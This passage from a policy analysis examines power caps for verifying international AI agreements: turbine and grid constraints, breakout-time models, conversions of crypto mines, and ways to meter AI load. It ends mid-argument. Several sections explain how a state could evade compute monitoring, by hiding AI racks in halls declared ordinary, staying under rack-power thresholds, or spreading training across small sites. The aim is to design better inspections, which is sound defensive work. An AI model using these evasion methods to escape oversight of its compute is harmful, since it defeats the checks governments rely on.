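Many other developers plan to generate their own power, but few have finished building their plants. The IEA used satellite images to track 63 on-site power projects with a combined capacity of 50 GW. In February 2025, nearly 90 percent of that capacity showed no sign of construction, and a year later 75 percent still showed none. The completed share stayed at about 5 percent.

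Turbine supply is the main obstacle. The leading manufacturers can make 50 to 60 GW a year for all customers worldwide, and a new order may take five years or more to arrive. xAI avoided this wait by using portable turbines, but there are probably too few for every developer to do the same. On-site plants also need permits and enough pipeline capacity, and the IEA doubts that building them will always be faster than waiting for a grid connection.

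On-site turbines are also expensive, partly because reliable power requires spares. The IEA estimates that on-site electricity in the United States costs $180 to $220 per MWh if each turbine is available for 85 percent of the year, compared with as little as $60 from the grid in Texas or Louisiana. A government in a hurry to build a secret site might accept that cost, or save time by omitting the spares and letting some of its chips stop whenever a turbine failed.

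Fuel cells produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Some developers choose them where limits on noise or air pollution are strict. They could help a developer who can't get turbines, but most fuel cells still need a gas pipeline.

Batteries mostly make other sources easier to use. A typical small gas turbine takes about five minutes to reach full output after starting, according to the IEA, so on-site plants need batteries to cover sudden swings in power demand from AI training. Batteries can also keep a site running through a brief cut in grid supply, but a 100 MW site would need 400 MWh of storage to last four hours. China has about 99 percent of the world's manufacturing capacity for the most common type of grid battery, so other countries that use batteries to add capacity faster depend on Chinese factories.

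### Flexible connections

A data center can also shorten the wait by accepting a connection that the grid operator can cut back when electricity is scarce. Grids have enough capacity for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so much of it is unused the rest of the time. A data center that agrees to use less power during the peak hours can use this spare capacity for the rest of the year.

In a February 2025 study from Duke University, Norris, Profeta and colleagues, in *Rethinking Load Growth*, estimated how much new demand the existing US system could take on these terms. They examined the 22 largest grid regions, which serve about 95 percent of US demand. For each one, they calculated how much constant new demand it could add before the total exceeded what planners had prepared to serve, if the new users cut back whenever necessary. They measured those cuts as a rate:

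curtailment rate = energy that new users give up in a year ÷ energy they would use at full power all year

Suppose a region's demand peaks at 100 GW but exceeds 95 GW for only 55 hours a year. New data centers drawing a constant 5 GW would push the total above 100 GW only during those hours. If the average excess were 2 GW, they would have to cut 110 GWh of the 43,800 GWh they would otherwise use in a year, a curtailment rate of 0.25 percent.

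At that rate, the 22 regions could take 76 GW of new demand, and at 1 percent they could take 126 GW, according to Utility Dive. Enlit World's *Significant flexible load potential for US grid finds Duke study* puts the lower figure at about 10 percent of current US peak demand. The lower figure is also about two and a half times the power needed by all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. In exchange, the new users would lose the equivalent of 22 hours a year at full power, or 88 hours at the 1 percent rate. At a rate of 0.5 percent, the regions with the most room are PJM with 18 GW, the Midcontinent grid with 15 GW, Texas and the Southwest Power Pool with 10 GW each, and Southern Company with 8 GW, according to S&P Global.

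These totals probably overstate how much developers could connect quickly. A region can have spare capacity while the lines to a particular site are full, and a new site still needs a substation. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) similarly argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but has trouble getting it to them.

The rules are also unsettled. PJM proposed to cut back power to large users that hadn't arranged matching new generation, but FERC rejected most of the plan in October 2026, saying it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

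Data centers can use some spare power without a new grid connection. The IEA cites a study that found large cloud companies' data centers used an average of 75 percent of their grid-connected capacity over a year, while smaller colocation sites used 57 percent. Owners need some of that margin for hot days and busy periods, but they could use part of it to power more chips as soon as the chips arrived.

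### China and the Gulf states

China adds generating capacity much faster than the United States. In 2024, China added 429 GW and the United States added 51 GW, figures that OpenAI used in 2025 to argue that the US should add 100 GW a year. Most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which produce far less on average than their rated capacity, so the gap in electricity produced is smaller than the gap in capacity, though still large. US developers planned to add only 6.3 GW of gas plants in 2026, according to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency.

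In China, advanced chips are probably scarcer than power. The scale of chip smuggling suggests that Chinese companies can't get enough of them legally. The IEA also reports that senior officials have warned against building too many data centers and that developers recently canceled many projects. But if China got the chips, other governments would probably have less warning of a new site there than of one in the United States. A power cap that relied on slow construction would therefore protect the two sides unequally.

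The Gulf states have plenty of gas, and their state-owned utilities can give favored projects priority. The Middle East has almost 10 GW of data centers planned, and the gigawatt-scale projects alone total about ten times the region's existing data-center capacity. Most are at an early stage, so it is too soon to know whether the region can build them quickly. Gulf developers have to buy turbines from the same manufacturers as everyone else. The 2026 conflict, which damaged Qatar's Ras Laffan gas complex and partly closed the Strait of Hormuz, may also delay some projects.

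### When power is the slowest input

For the AI industry as a whole, chips and money limit growth about as much as power does. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and analysts cited by the IEA estimate that current production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. A new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation.

Money may be an even tighter limit on new capacity. The most advanced AI data centers cost $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, including the computers. Large cloud companies and newer AI cloud providers planned to invest $715 billion in 2026, enough for 14 to 18 GW if all of it went to such sites. Energy equipment accounts for only about 20 percent of data-center investment.

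Which part of a data-center project takes longest depends on what the developer already has. If a company has chips and money but wants a new, fully reliable grid connection in a crowded area such as northern Virginia, power takes longest, often by several years. A company that already has a grid connection, or has turbines and a gas pipeline, will probably wait longer for its chips and building than for power. For a smaller company, raising the money may take longest.

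A government that broke a power cap could avoid most of the five-to-ten-year wait by moving its project to the front of the queue, waiving permits and cutting off other customers. It would still need transformers and either turbines or a strong grid nearby. New transformers and turbines take years to arrive, but a government could stockpile them or take them from other projects. Inspectors who wanted early warning would therefore have to track spare transformers and turbines as well as construction sites.

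## How quickly undeclared capacity could matter

An illegal data center becomes dangerous only after it has run long enough to train a model that the agreement forbids. Breakout time is how long that takes, counted from the first violation. If other governments need one year to notice and respond, a breakout time of two years leaves room for some mistakes, but with a breakout time of six months, the model could be trained before they respond.

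To calculate breakout time, negotiators have to specify which party they are worried about, how much capacity it starts with, what level of computation is forbidden, and which act counts as the start of the breakout. The choice of starting act is important because, if the agreement allows a party to stockpile transformers and chips, the party can finish much of its preparation before that act.

*AI breakout time*, a September 2026 forum post, borrows the idea of breakout time from the nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. It argues for a target of two to three years for AI, on the grounds that AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment and the true figure should be at least one year even if the estimate is badly wrong. The post defines dangerous AI by its capabilities, such as improving itself without human help or enabling a biological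 attack.

A power cap must be based on a computing limit that inspectors can convert into megawatts. The examples here use a training run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. This number is illustrative, and nobody knows whether training runs become dangerous at that size.

### Breaking out openly or in secret

A party that breaks out openly, by withdrawing from the agreement or expelling the inspectors, can use every data center it has declared. With 2,000 MW of declared sites and 2026 chips, it could do 5 × 10²⁷ operations in about 18 days if it used all of them for one training run. Nobody can build a large data center in 18 days, so new power capacity hardly affects this kind of breakout. The number of megawatts the cap allowed matters much more.

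Withdrawal clauses usually require notice, which gives the other parties some warning but also delays parties that want to respond. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a state outside the agreement that starts far behind and then acquires enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit. If that state built data centers as fast as xAI, members that had to give a year's notice could lose their lead before they were free to act.

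In a secret breakout, the party keeps complying at its declared sites and builds somewhere else. This takes longer, but its rivals do not expand in the meantime. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the team behind the AI Futures Project's scenario, treats the collapse of a deal as the bigger danger. A colleague of the author puts the chance that a slowdown agreement breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50 percent. The author puts the chance that a secret project overtakes the agreement, or is on track to, at about 20 percent. Both figures are personal judgments about a different kind of agreement, but they are a reason not to design a cap around hidden sites alone.

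### A simple model

Breakout time has two parts:

breakout time = preparation time + running time

Preparation covers power, buildings and chips. A party can work on all three at once, so the slowest one determines how long it takes. Running time depends on the forbidden level of computation and the capacity that the party adds:

running time in months = N ÷ P

P is the added power capacity in megawatts, and N is the number of megawatt-months that the forbidden run needs. A megawatt-month is one megawatt for one month, or about 730 MWh. A 100 MW site full of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks can do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ 8-bit operations in 90 days at 40 percent utilization, or 4.3 × 10²⁴ per megawatt-month. At that rate, a run of 5 × 10²⁷ operations has an N of about 1,170. A party could finish it in about five weeks with 1,000 MW or about a year with 100 MW.

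P counts only power that has chips to use it. A party with an idle 1,000 MW grid connection and no AI chips has a P of zero, and its breakout time is the time it needs to get chips. That could be very long if other governments control chip sales. Because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips and only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, Koopmanschap and Barten think the parties could track every new chip, and could halt production altogether if tracking failed.

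By contrast, power would be the main limit for a party that had stockpiled chips. Suppose it had 660,000 H100s in a warehouse, matching Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025. Running in 8-bit format, they could finish the forbidden run in less than four months, but they would need about 1.1 GW. With only 200 MW, the party could run fewer than a fifth of them, and the work would take more than 20 months. A power cap would be most useful in this situation.

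Some proposals would create such stockpiles on purpose. In the Plan A scenario, the United States, China and other countries each keep chips in "cold storage" to fall back on if the deal collapses and they destroy one another's data centers. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, these reserves would match the countries' shares of computing before the deal: 80 percent for the United States, 8 for China and 12 for everyone else. How soon each country could use its reserve would depend on how much spare power it had.

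### Three ways to add capacity

In the first case, a party builds a new 1,000 MW site. Preparation takes two years, which is within Epoch AI's range of 1 to 3.6 years for sites of that size.

In the second case, the party converts a 200 MW cryptocurrency mine that already has a grid connection. Preparation takes a year.

In the third case, the party opens one 10 MW site every month, starting six months after it begins work. If it adds *a* megawatts per month, it has accumulated *a*t² ÷ 2 megawatt-months after t months, so it reaches N when t = √(2N ÷ *a*). With *a* = 10, that takes a little over 15 months.

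| Case | Preparation (months) | Running time (months) | Breakout time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New 1,000 MW site | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Converted 200 MW mine | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| One 10 MW site a month | 6 | 15 | 21 |

All three assume that the party has the chips by the time the power is ready. The new site needs about 232,000 Rubin GPUs and the converted mine about 46,000.

The largest site has the longest breakout time, because the party would spend two years building it before a five-week run. A party in a hurry would do better with a site like xAI's Colossus 1, which took about eight months from the purchase of an empty factory to the first chips. With 150 MW, the forbidden run would take another eight months, for a breakout time of about 16 months.

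The third case is optimistic about how well separate sites can work together, because links between distant sites are much slower than cables inside a building. If slow links wasted half the computation, breakout would take about 28 months instead of 21.

A party could also use far smaller sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, examines this in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). The paper considers the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, which would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s need about 27 kW with cooling, less than a fast charger for electric cars, so no electricity company would notice one such site.

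MIRI simulated training across many unregistered sites and found that the draft would not have prevented it. MIRI now proposes also limiting each cluster's memory, which would nearly double the cost of such training and require five times as many sites. A frontier-scale run would then need tens of thousands of sites. Technicians would have to visit each one, and MIRI thinks some technicians would almost certainly reveal the project. Money is less of an obstacle for a state, since *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that secretly training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $441 million.

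### What happened when miners switched to AI

Cryptocurrency miners have tested the second case, because many of them own large grid connections that AI companies want. Core Scientific, a US bitcoin miner, is converting most of its sites to data centers for AI customers. It had energized about 350 MW for the cloud company CoreWeave by early March 2026 and expected to deliver about 590 MW by early 2027.

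Data-center capacity takes time to enter use after it receives power. Core Scientific's sites generally begin billing within 90 days of receiving power, its chief executive said on an earnings call transcribed by MarketBeat (2026). At the time of the call, customers were paying for close to 200 MW. The company had planned to have 250 MW ready for billing by the end of 2025, according to Quartr's *Core Scientific (CORZ) Q3 2025 earnings summary*, but it was still billing for only 243 MW when it announced its results for the first quarter of 2026. The figure rose to 485 MW in its third-quarter results, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026).

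Core Scientific took around 20 months to go from deciding to demolish some of its mining assets to having 350 MW of energized capacity. Its accounts help to date the decision. The company had to restate its results because it had kept mining assets on its books at full value after committing to demolish them. The earliest quarter it restated ended in June 2024, so it had decided to demolish some of them by then.

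Some of this was expansion or new construction rather than conversion. *Core Scientific Energizes 350MW, Secures 590MW CoreWeave Build for Early 2027 Completion*, a summary of the same earnings call, describes five facilities the company had started in the previous 14 months. Those at Denton and Marble expanded existing sites, while those in Muskogee and Georgia were new campuses. A clearer test of conversion is under way at Pecos, Texas, where the company plans to turn a mine into 200 MW of AI capacity in about 12 months, according to Circlo. The model's second case uses that plan. Given the company's record, a delay of a few months would not be surprising.

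An AI company can use little of a bitcoin mine, as the demolitions show. Bitcoin machines work independently and can stop at any moment, so a mine usually needs only simple ventilation and little or no backup power. AI racks need liquid cooling, much denser wiring, fast networks and batteries. The restated accounts include $123 million of write-downs on property and equipment in 2024. The owner mainly keeps the land, the substation and the right to draw power.

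A smaller project also suggests that rebuilding is expensive. Enki AI's *Core Scientific AI Pivot, $1.2 B Core Weave Deal* reports that the miner Bitfarms signed a $128 million supply agreement in November 2025 to convert an 18 MW site in Washington State, or about $7 million per megawatt. An AI data center costs $40 million to $50 million per megawatt including its computers, so the agreement probably didn't cover the chips.

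These companies had customers to satisfy and no reason to hide their work. A government building in secret could save time by leaving out the backup generators and starting training as soon as the first hall was ready. Keeping demolition crews, electricians and suppliers quiet would probably slow it down somewhat.

### How much the assumptions matter

This table changes one assumption at a time and gives the breakout time in months.

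| Assumption | New 1,000 MW site | Converted 200 MW mine | One 10 MW site a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 24 | 13 | 11 |
| Limit of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 36 | 71 | 54 |
| Training in 16-bit format | 29 | 38 | 38 |
| Efficiency after two years at 34% a year | 25 | 15 | 17 |
| Chips for only 50 MW | 47 | 35 | 32 |

The new site's breakout time depends almost entirely on construction time and the supply of chips. If the party has chips for only 50 MW, most of the site's power goes unused and its breakout time nearly doubles. Breakout time in the other two cases is much more sensitive to the limit and the number format, because the party has less power and spends longer running the chips.

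The limit on training compute has the largest effect of any number in the model and is also the least certain. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A 1 MW site with Vera Rubin racks could perform that many operations in about a week. A power cap can't give useful warning of a violation that small, so an agreement with such a low limit has to rely on finding and registering the chips themselves.

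### Time to detect, attribute and respond

Other governments first have to notice a suspicious site, then establish who controls it and whether it holds AI chips, which its owner may deny. They then have to agree on a response, such as sanctions, a halt to chip sales, sabotage or restarting their own AI programs, and the response takes time to work.

Suppose it takes six months to attribute a site and another six for the response to work. Analysts must then notice the violation at least 12 months before breakout. For the new site, this means by month 13, when a gigawatt campus is half built and very hard to miss. For the converted mine, the deadline is month 6, and the usual signs are weak because the substation and power lines were already there and the mine's electricity use may even fall during the work. Analysts would have to spot the demolition or the new cooling equipment.

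The deadline for the small sites is month 9, when only three of them are running. Other governments would probably find at least one site eventually, but perhaps too late to help.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this comparison into a formal model. A leading country and a follower six months behind it both agree to pause, and the follower then resumes in secret. The leader keeps its lead only if

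D + ℓ < T

where D is the time it takes to detect the violation, ℓ is the time it takes to respond, and T is the time the follower needs to catch up. (The leader is also safe if the pause is due to end before the follower catches up.) In Gan's example, T is 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. Neither country has improved its AI in the meantime. But computing capacity keeps doubling every six months, so a follower that cheats later has more of it to use. Inspectors who took ten months to find a violation would be in time at the start of the pause and too late a year into it.

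A power cap would slow this decline. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing capacity, so if capacity doubles every six months, research speed doubles every year. Under a fixed power cap, capacity would grow only as fast as efficiency. If efficiency improves by 34 percent a year, research speed would take almost five years to double. This is a good argument for limiting power or chips during a pause instead of only limiting what companies may train.

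In Gan's model, the example payoffs make a 32 percent chance of catching a violation in time enough to deter cheating, because a party that is caught enters a costly and dangerous race. But a party that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Gan chose the payoffs as illustrations, and deterring a government that valued victory more highly would require a higher chance of detection.

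A follower that overtakes a paused leader may not keep its lead. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. A secret breakout in that example is decisive only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance for a cyberattack.

Forethought, a research organization, worries more about open breakout from a large stock of computers. Plan A pauses AI software development while computing capacity grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, about five times faster. By that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

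At that speed, even a few days' delay could be too long. Forethought doubts that governments could detect a violation and destroy the violator's data centers in time, and doubts even more that they would choose to destroy them. Under Plan A, a government that destroyed its rival's data centers would expect to lose its own. Forethought leans toward freezing computing capacity first and letting software improve slowly. A power cap would do roughly that, although better chips would still add capacity every year.

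### When dangerous AI needs less computation

The most serious objection to all these calculations is that the forbidden level will become outdated. As algorithms become more efficient, breakout time would shrink even if every party obeyed the cap.

The size of the effect depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year and hardware improves by 34 percent a year. After two years, the capability that needed 1,170 megawatt-months would need about 72. A single 10 MW site could do the work in about seven months, and a party opening one such site a month would break out in 10 months instead of 21. If algorithms improved by only 30 percent a year, the work would need about 390 megawatt-months, and the same party would take about 15 months.

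Supporters of a cap can reply that governments could lower it. Lowering it would work against open breakout, where running time is the only obstacle. In the faster scenario, the breakout time for a party with 2,000 MW of declared capacity would fall from 18 days to about one. To restore the 18 days, the parties would have to cut that capacity to about 124 MW, or to about 660 MW in the slower scenario.

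A lower cap does much less against secret sites, because it doesn't remove hidden chips. Earlier detection is more useful there, since each month gained allows another month to respond. Construction time also limits how far breakout time can shrink, because converting the mine would still take a year however good algorithms become. But a party that needs less computation can use smaller sites, which are quicker to build and harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computation required falls, the search for hidden data centers will fail before chip tracking or the monitoring of known sites does.

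The parties could also try to slow algorithmic progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 ways to check that researchers are obeying limits on AI research, some aimed at secret projects and others at declared organizations. *AI breakout time* predicts that a ban on efficiency research would stop most of it, but not all. It suggests that if someone leaked a method that made training 20 percent more efficient, the authority in charge should consider destroying the best permitted model and moving the limit back to the previous one.

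Requiring companies to publish their training code would let outside experts see what the companies were doing, but it would also shorten the breakout time of anyone with hidden chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that secret projects could use about 38 percent of all progress in AI capability under such a requirement, compared with 7 percent if researchers worked in near-total isolation.

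## Sites that mix AI with other computing

At many sites, inspectors wouldn't know how much of the power goes to AI, although estimates of breakout time assume that they do. A cloud company may store customers' files and run web servers in the halls next to its AI racks. A research center may run climate models and language models in the same building, and a cryptocurrency mine may share a substation with an AI hall. One utility contract and one main meter can cover both the AI and the other computing.

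The main meter also measures electricity used by equipment that does no computing. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, all servers together use about 60 percent of the electricity in modern data centers. Storage uses about 5 percent and networking up to 5 percent. Cooling uses from 7 percent at efficient cloud sites to more than 30 percent at inefficient company-owned ones.

### AI's share of data-center electricity

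Nobody meters AI separately across the industry, so all estimates of AI's share of data-center electricity rely on modeling. Our World in Data notes in *Share of total electricity demand coming from data centers* (2026) that its country figures can't be split into AI and other uses. Published estimates of AI's share for 2025 range from under 10 percent to about 35 percent.

The highest figure follows from the IEA's forecasts. The IEA expects total use to rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, with AI-focused sites tripling theirs and conventional ones using 40 percent more. If A is what the AI-focused sites used in 2025, then:

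3A + 1.4 × (485 − A) = 950

This gives an A of about 170 TWh, or 35 percent of the total. Because the growth rates are rounded, the share is better stated as "about a third." A includes all electricity used at AI-focused sites, including for cooling, but not the electricity used by AI servers at other sites.

Gartner (2026), a consulting firm, counts servers instead of sites. It estimates that AI servers used 95 of the 447 TWh that data centers consumed in 2025, or 21 percent, and forecasts 175 of 565 TWh in 2026, or 31 percent. These totals include cooling and other infrastructure, which Gartner lists separately from servers. Dividing that electricity between AI and conventional servers in proportion to their own use would raise AI's share to 33 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. Much of the apparent disagreement with the IEA therefore comes from how the electricity for cooling is assigned.

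Bizo (2025), in *Gen AI power consumption surges higher faster*, gives a much lower estimate. He used Nvidia GPU shipments to project that generative AI would use 5 GW of IT power by the end of 2025 and about 38 TWh a year, or 8 percent of the IEA's total. A steady 5 GW at his assumed PUE of 1.3 would use 57 TWh a year, so the 38 TWh presumably reflects a load that grew during the year. Bizo argues that other models exaggerate because AI servers seldom run near their rated power and even training clusters are busy only about 70 percent of the time. But he wrote in May 2025 and left out AI that isn't generative, so his figure probably understates the power used by all the AI chips a cap would cover. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites intermediate estimates of 10 to 20 percent.

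In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) expect AI servers to use 55 percent of data-center electricity in 2030, not counting the electricity used to cool them. They multiplied the number of servers of each type in operation by that type's average power, and left out cryptocurrency mining. The result depends heavily on how busy the servers are, which few operators disclose. When they changed their assumptions for both the idle power and the utilization of servers running AI models for users from 20 to 30 percent, their estimate of total data-center electricity use rose by a fifth with the same number of servers.

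If AI used about a third of data-center power in 2025, a cap on all data centers would have restricted about two megawatts of other computing for every megawatt of AI. That ratio is falling quickly and is already much lower at campuses built for AI. The difficult sites are large cloud campuses where AI accounts for a substantial part of the load, but far from all of it.

### A 300 MW campus

Suppose a campus draws a steady 300 MW, and its owner truthfully declares 40 percent of that, or 120 MW, as AI. The other 180 MW goes to ordinary servers and storage, and both figures include cooling. The owner then replaces 120 MW of ordinary equipment with Vera Rubin racks that use the same amount of power. The main meter still reads 300 MW, but AI now uses 240 MW.

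With a PUE of 1.2, the new racks and their network get 100 MW of IT power, enough for 386 racks, or about 27,800 GPUs. At 40 percent utilization, they add about 1.5 × 10²⁷ 8-bit operations in 90 days, three times Epoch AI's estimate of the computing used to train Grok 4. The main meter does not show this addition. Under NVIDIA's more optimistic specification for a 100 MW site, the addition would be 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

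The table shows smaller and larger swaps. Its last column shows how long a training run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take using all the AI servers on the campus.

| Ordinary load replaced | AI share of campus | Added GPUs | Added 8-bit FLOP in 90 days | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0 | 0 | 9.8 months |
| 30 MW | 50% | 7,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 months |
| 60 MW | 60% | 13,900 | 7.6 × 10²⁶ | 6.5 months |
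| 120 MW | 80% | 27,800 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 4.9 months |
| 180 MW | 100% | 41,700 | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 3.9 months |

Anyone inside would notice the swap, because 386 AI racks would replace about 9,100 ordinary racks of 11 kW each and leave most of the floor empty. From outside, analysts might see new cooling equipment, but server deliveries would look normal. A third of the operators who answered a survey for Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026) replace their servers at least every three years, so an owner could make the change gradually.

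Sudden power swings recorded by a faster meter are good evidence of AI training, since ordinary servers don't have them. But a smooth load doesn't rule out AI, because NVIDIA now builds energy storage into the power supplies of its racks, and its tests show that this smooths what the rack draws from the grid.

### Four ways to separate the AI load

| Method | What the owner reveals | Cost | Likely error |
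|---|---|---|---|
| Count the whole site | Total power use | Low: a meter on each supply | Counts ordinary computing as AI |
| Meter AI halls separately | Size of the AI operation and when it is busy | Moderate: sealed meters and wiring checks | Misses AI chips in other halls |
| Count racks above a power threshold | Power of each rack | Moderate: readings from thousands of racks | Misses AI chips in less dense racks and counts some scientific systems |
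| Inspect the equipment | Types and numbers of chips | High: repeated visits by trained staff | Small on the day of a visit, larger between visits |

At the 300 MW campus, counting the whole site's power as AI power would overstate AI's use by 180 MW at the start and by 60 MW after the swap, but would never understate it.

Separate metering looks like the natural remedy, and some of the equipment is already installed. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost all operators can get figures for total and IT power. Measuring IT power hall by hall takes more meters, and a hall with duplicate power feeds needs a meter on each feed. Inspectors would probably not want to rely on the owner's existing sensors, since 7 percent of the operators surveyed lack confidence in the accuracy of their own operational data and 14 percent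 lack confidence in its completeness.

Shared cooling causes a small error. The campus uses 50 MW for cooling and electrical losses, and allocating this in proportion to IT power would assign 20 MW to the original AI halls. But AI halls tend to be more efficient. Smith and colleagues estimate an average PUE of 1.145 for AI facilities in the United States in 2024, compared with 1.45 for all data centers. At 1.145, the AI halls' share would be between 14 and 15 MW. The parties could avoid disputes over this share by capping the AI halls' IT power.

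The error could be much larger if the owner installs the new AI racks in halls it has declared as ordinary. The meters would still accurately show 100 MW of IT power for the AI halls and 150 MW for the ordinary halls, so inspectors would miss the whole swap. Separate metering therefore works only if someone also checks that the ordinary halls contain no AI chips.

### Rack power as a marker of AI

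Inspectors could make that check without identifying any chips if AI racks always used far more power than other racks. AI racks do use far more on average. In Donnellan and colleagues' survey of more than 800 owners and operators, the typical rack averaged 11 kW, or 7.8 kW excluding a few very dense sites. Current AI racks use more than ten times as much. Lenovo Press lists Lenovo's version of NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 at 135 kW, with peaks of up to 155 kW, and a Vera Rubin rack needs 227 kW.

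Dense scientific computers overlap with this range. A tender document from CSIR, a South African public research organization, lists racks of HPE's Cray XD2000 at about 78 kW each. Lockwood reports that HPE's larger Cray EX4000 cabinet can take up to 400 kVA, or roughly 400 kW. ARCHER2, a British national supercomputer used for climate, materials and plasma research, is also a Cray EX system. *Emissions and energy efficiency on large-scale high performance computing facilities* (2023) lists two ordinary processors and no GPUs in each of ARCHER2's 5,860 nodes. Liquid cooling isn't a reliable sign of AI computing either, since HPE cools the EX4000 entirely with liquid.

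AI chips can also go into less dense racks. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* puts four DGX B300 systems, each with eight GPUs, in a standard rack that uses about 56 kW. Customers can adjust the layout to suit their building's power limits. A rack with one system would use about 14 kW, which is normal for a rack of ordinary servers.

The table covers two thresholds for power per rack, 30 kW and 100 kW. Donnellan and colleagues call a rack high-density at 30 kW and above.

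| Rack | Approximate power | Counted as AI at 30 kW? | Counted as AI at 100 kW? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ordinary servers | 11 kW | No | No |
| One DGX B300 | 14 kW | No (missed) | No (missed) |
| Four DGX B300s | 56 kW | Yes | No (missed) |
| Cray XD2000, scientific | 78 kW | Yes (wrongly) | No |
| GB300 NVL72 | 135 kW | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 227 kW | Yes | Yes |
| Cray EX4000 with CPUs only | Up to 400 kW | Yes (wrongly) | Yes (wrongly), if it uses more than 100 kW |

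Neither threshold works against an owner who wants to evade it. The owner of the 300 MW campus could stay under the 30 kW limit by putting two DGX systems in each rack, for a total of 28 kW per rack. It would take about 3,600 of these racks to use 100 MW of IT power, and the swap frees the space of 9,100 racks. The owner would lose some efficiency, because each DGX system directly connects only eight GPUs, while an NVL72 rack connects 72.

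The rule would also need to define a rack. The EX4000 cabinet is 46.5 inches wide, about twice the usual width, so an owner could argue that it counts as two. A single cabinet may also hold both kinds of chip. HPE's newer GX5000 rack accepts a mix of blades with GPUs and blades with only CPUs, according to insideHPC's *HPE Cray Announces Expanded Supercomputing Portfolio for AI and HPC* (2025).

Any fixed threshold would also catch more ordinary racks over time. Upsite's *What is Going on with Rack Density?* reports that AFCOM, an association of data-center managers, found an average of 27 kW per rack in 2026, up from 16 kW a year earlier. That is more than twice Uptime's average, probably because the two surveys reached different operators. In Uptime's survey, 59 percent of operators named business software such as databases as a reason for their densest racks, and 21 percent named training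 generative AI. Above 50 kW, though, the main reasons are scientific computing and AI training. Rack power is therefore useful for deciding which racks to open, but it is a poor measure of how much AI a site has.

### Spot checks

Inspectors can check a random sample of racks instead of opening every one. If a fraction f of the racks in the ordinary halls contains AI chips, an inspector who opens n racks at random will find at least one such rack with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

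Suppose the owner hides 10 MW of DGX systems among about 13,000 ordinary racks. At four systems per rack, they fill 179 racks, or 1.4 percent of the total, and the inspector has to open about 220 racks for a 95 percent chance of finding one of them. At one system per rack, they fill 714 racks, and opening 55 gives the same chance. Spreading the systems out helps them stay below a power threshold but makes them easier to find by spot checks, while concentrating them has the opposite effect, so the two methods work well together.

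An inspector would also need a list of what counts as an AI chip or server. Smith and colleagues count some CPU-only servers with extra memory and faster networking as AI servers. These would be hard to tell from ordinary servers, but they are unsuitable for training most models, so a cap aimed at large training runs could exclude them with little loss of effectiveness.

### Whether to cap the whole site

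Owners would object that a whole-site cap limits AI by also restricting the computing behind hospital records and bank payments. The effect on that computing depends partly on how fast it grows. Gartner expects conventional servers to use only 1.2 percent more electricity in 2026 and 2.4 percent more in 2027. At 2 percent a year, the campus's 180 MW of ordinary load would grow by 19 MW in five years. At the IEA's growth rate for conventional data centers, it would grow by 72 MW. Under a 300 MW cap, the owner would have to take that power from the AI halls or move ordinary work elsewhere.

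A whole-site cap requires no agreement about what counts as an AI server and no inspector inside the building, which is a real advantage between governments that don't trust each other. But if a campus uses 120 MW for AI and 180 MW for ordinary computing, a 300 MW cap would let the owner raise AI use to 300 MW by moving everything else out, and AI may well be the more profitable use. To hold AI to 120 MW with the main meter alone, the parties would have to cap the whole campus at 120 MW, which would displace all the ordinary computing. That would be hard to justify when a few hundred spot checks could protect most of it.

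A reasonable compromise would be to count all of a site's power as AI power unless the owner proves otherwise. To exclude halls used for other computing, the owner would have to accept sealed meters on them and random inspections inside. Inspectors could subtract those halls' power use from the site total without entering the AI halls, so the owner could keep its AI hardware private. The owner's other customers might not want inspectors near their servers, but they could move to a building that has no AI.

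## Why a power limit cannot tell training from inference

Sealed meters and random inspections could show how much of a site's power goes to AI chips, but not what the chips are doing. Many proposed agreements would restrict training and allow inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that enforcing such an agreement would require inspectors to tell the two apart on the hardware they monitor.

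A power cap doesn't do that. The argument is short:

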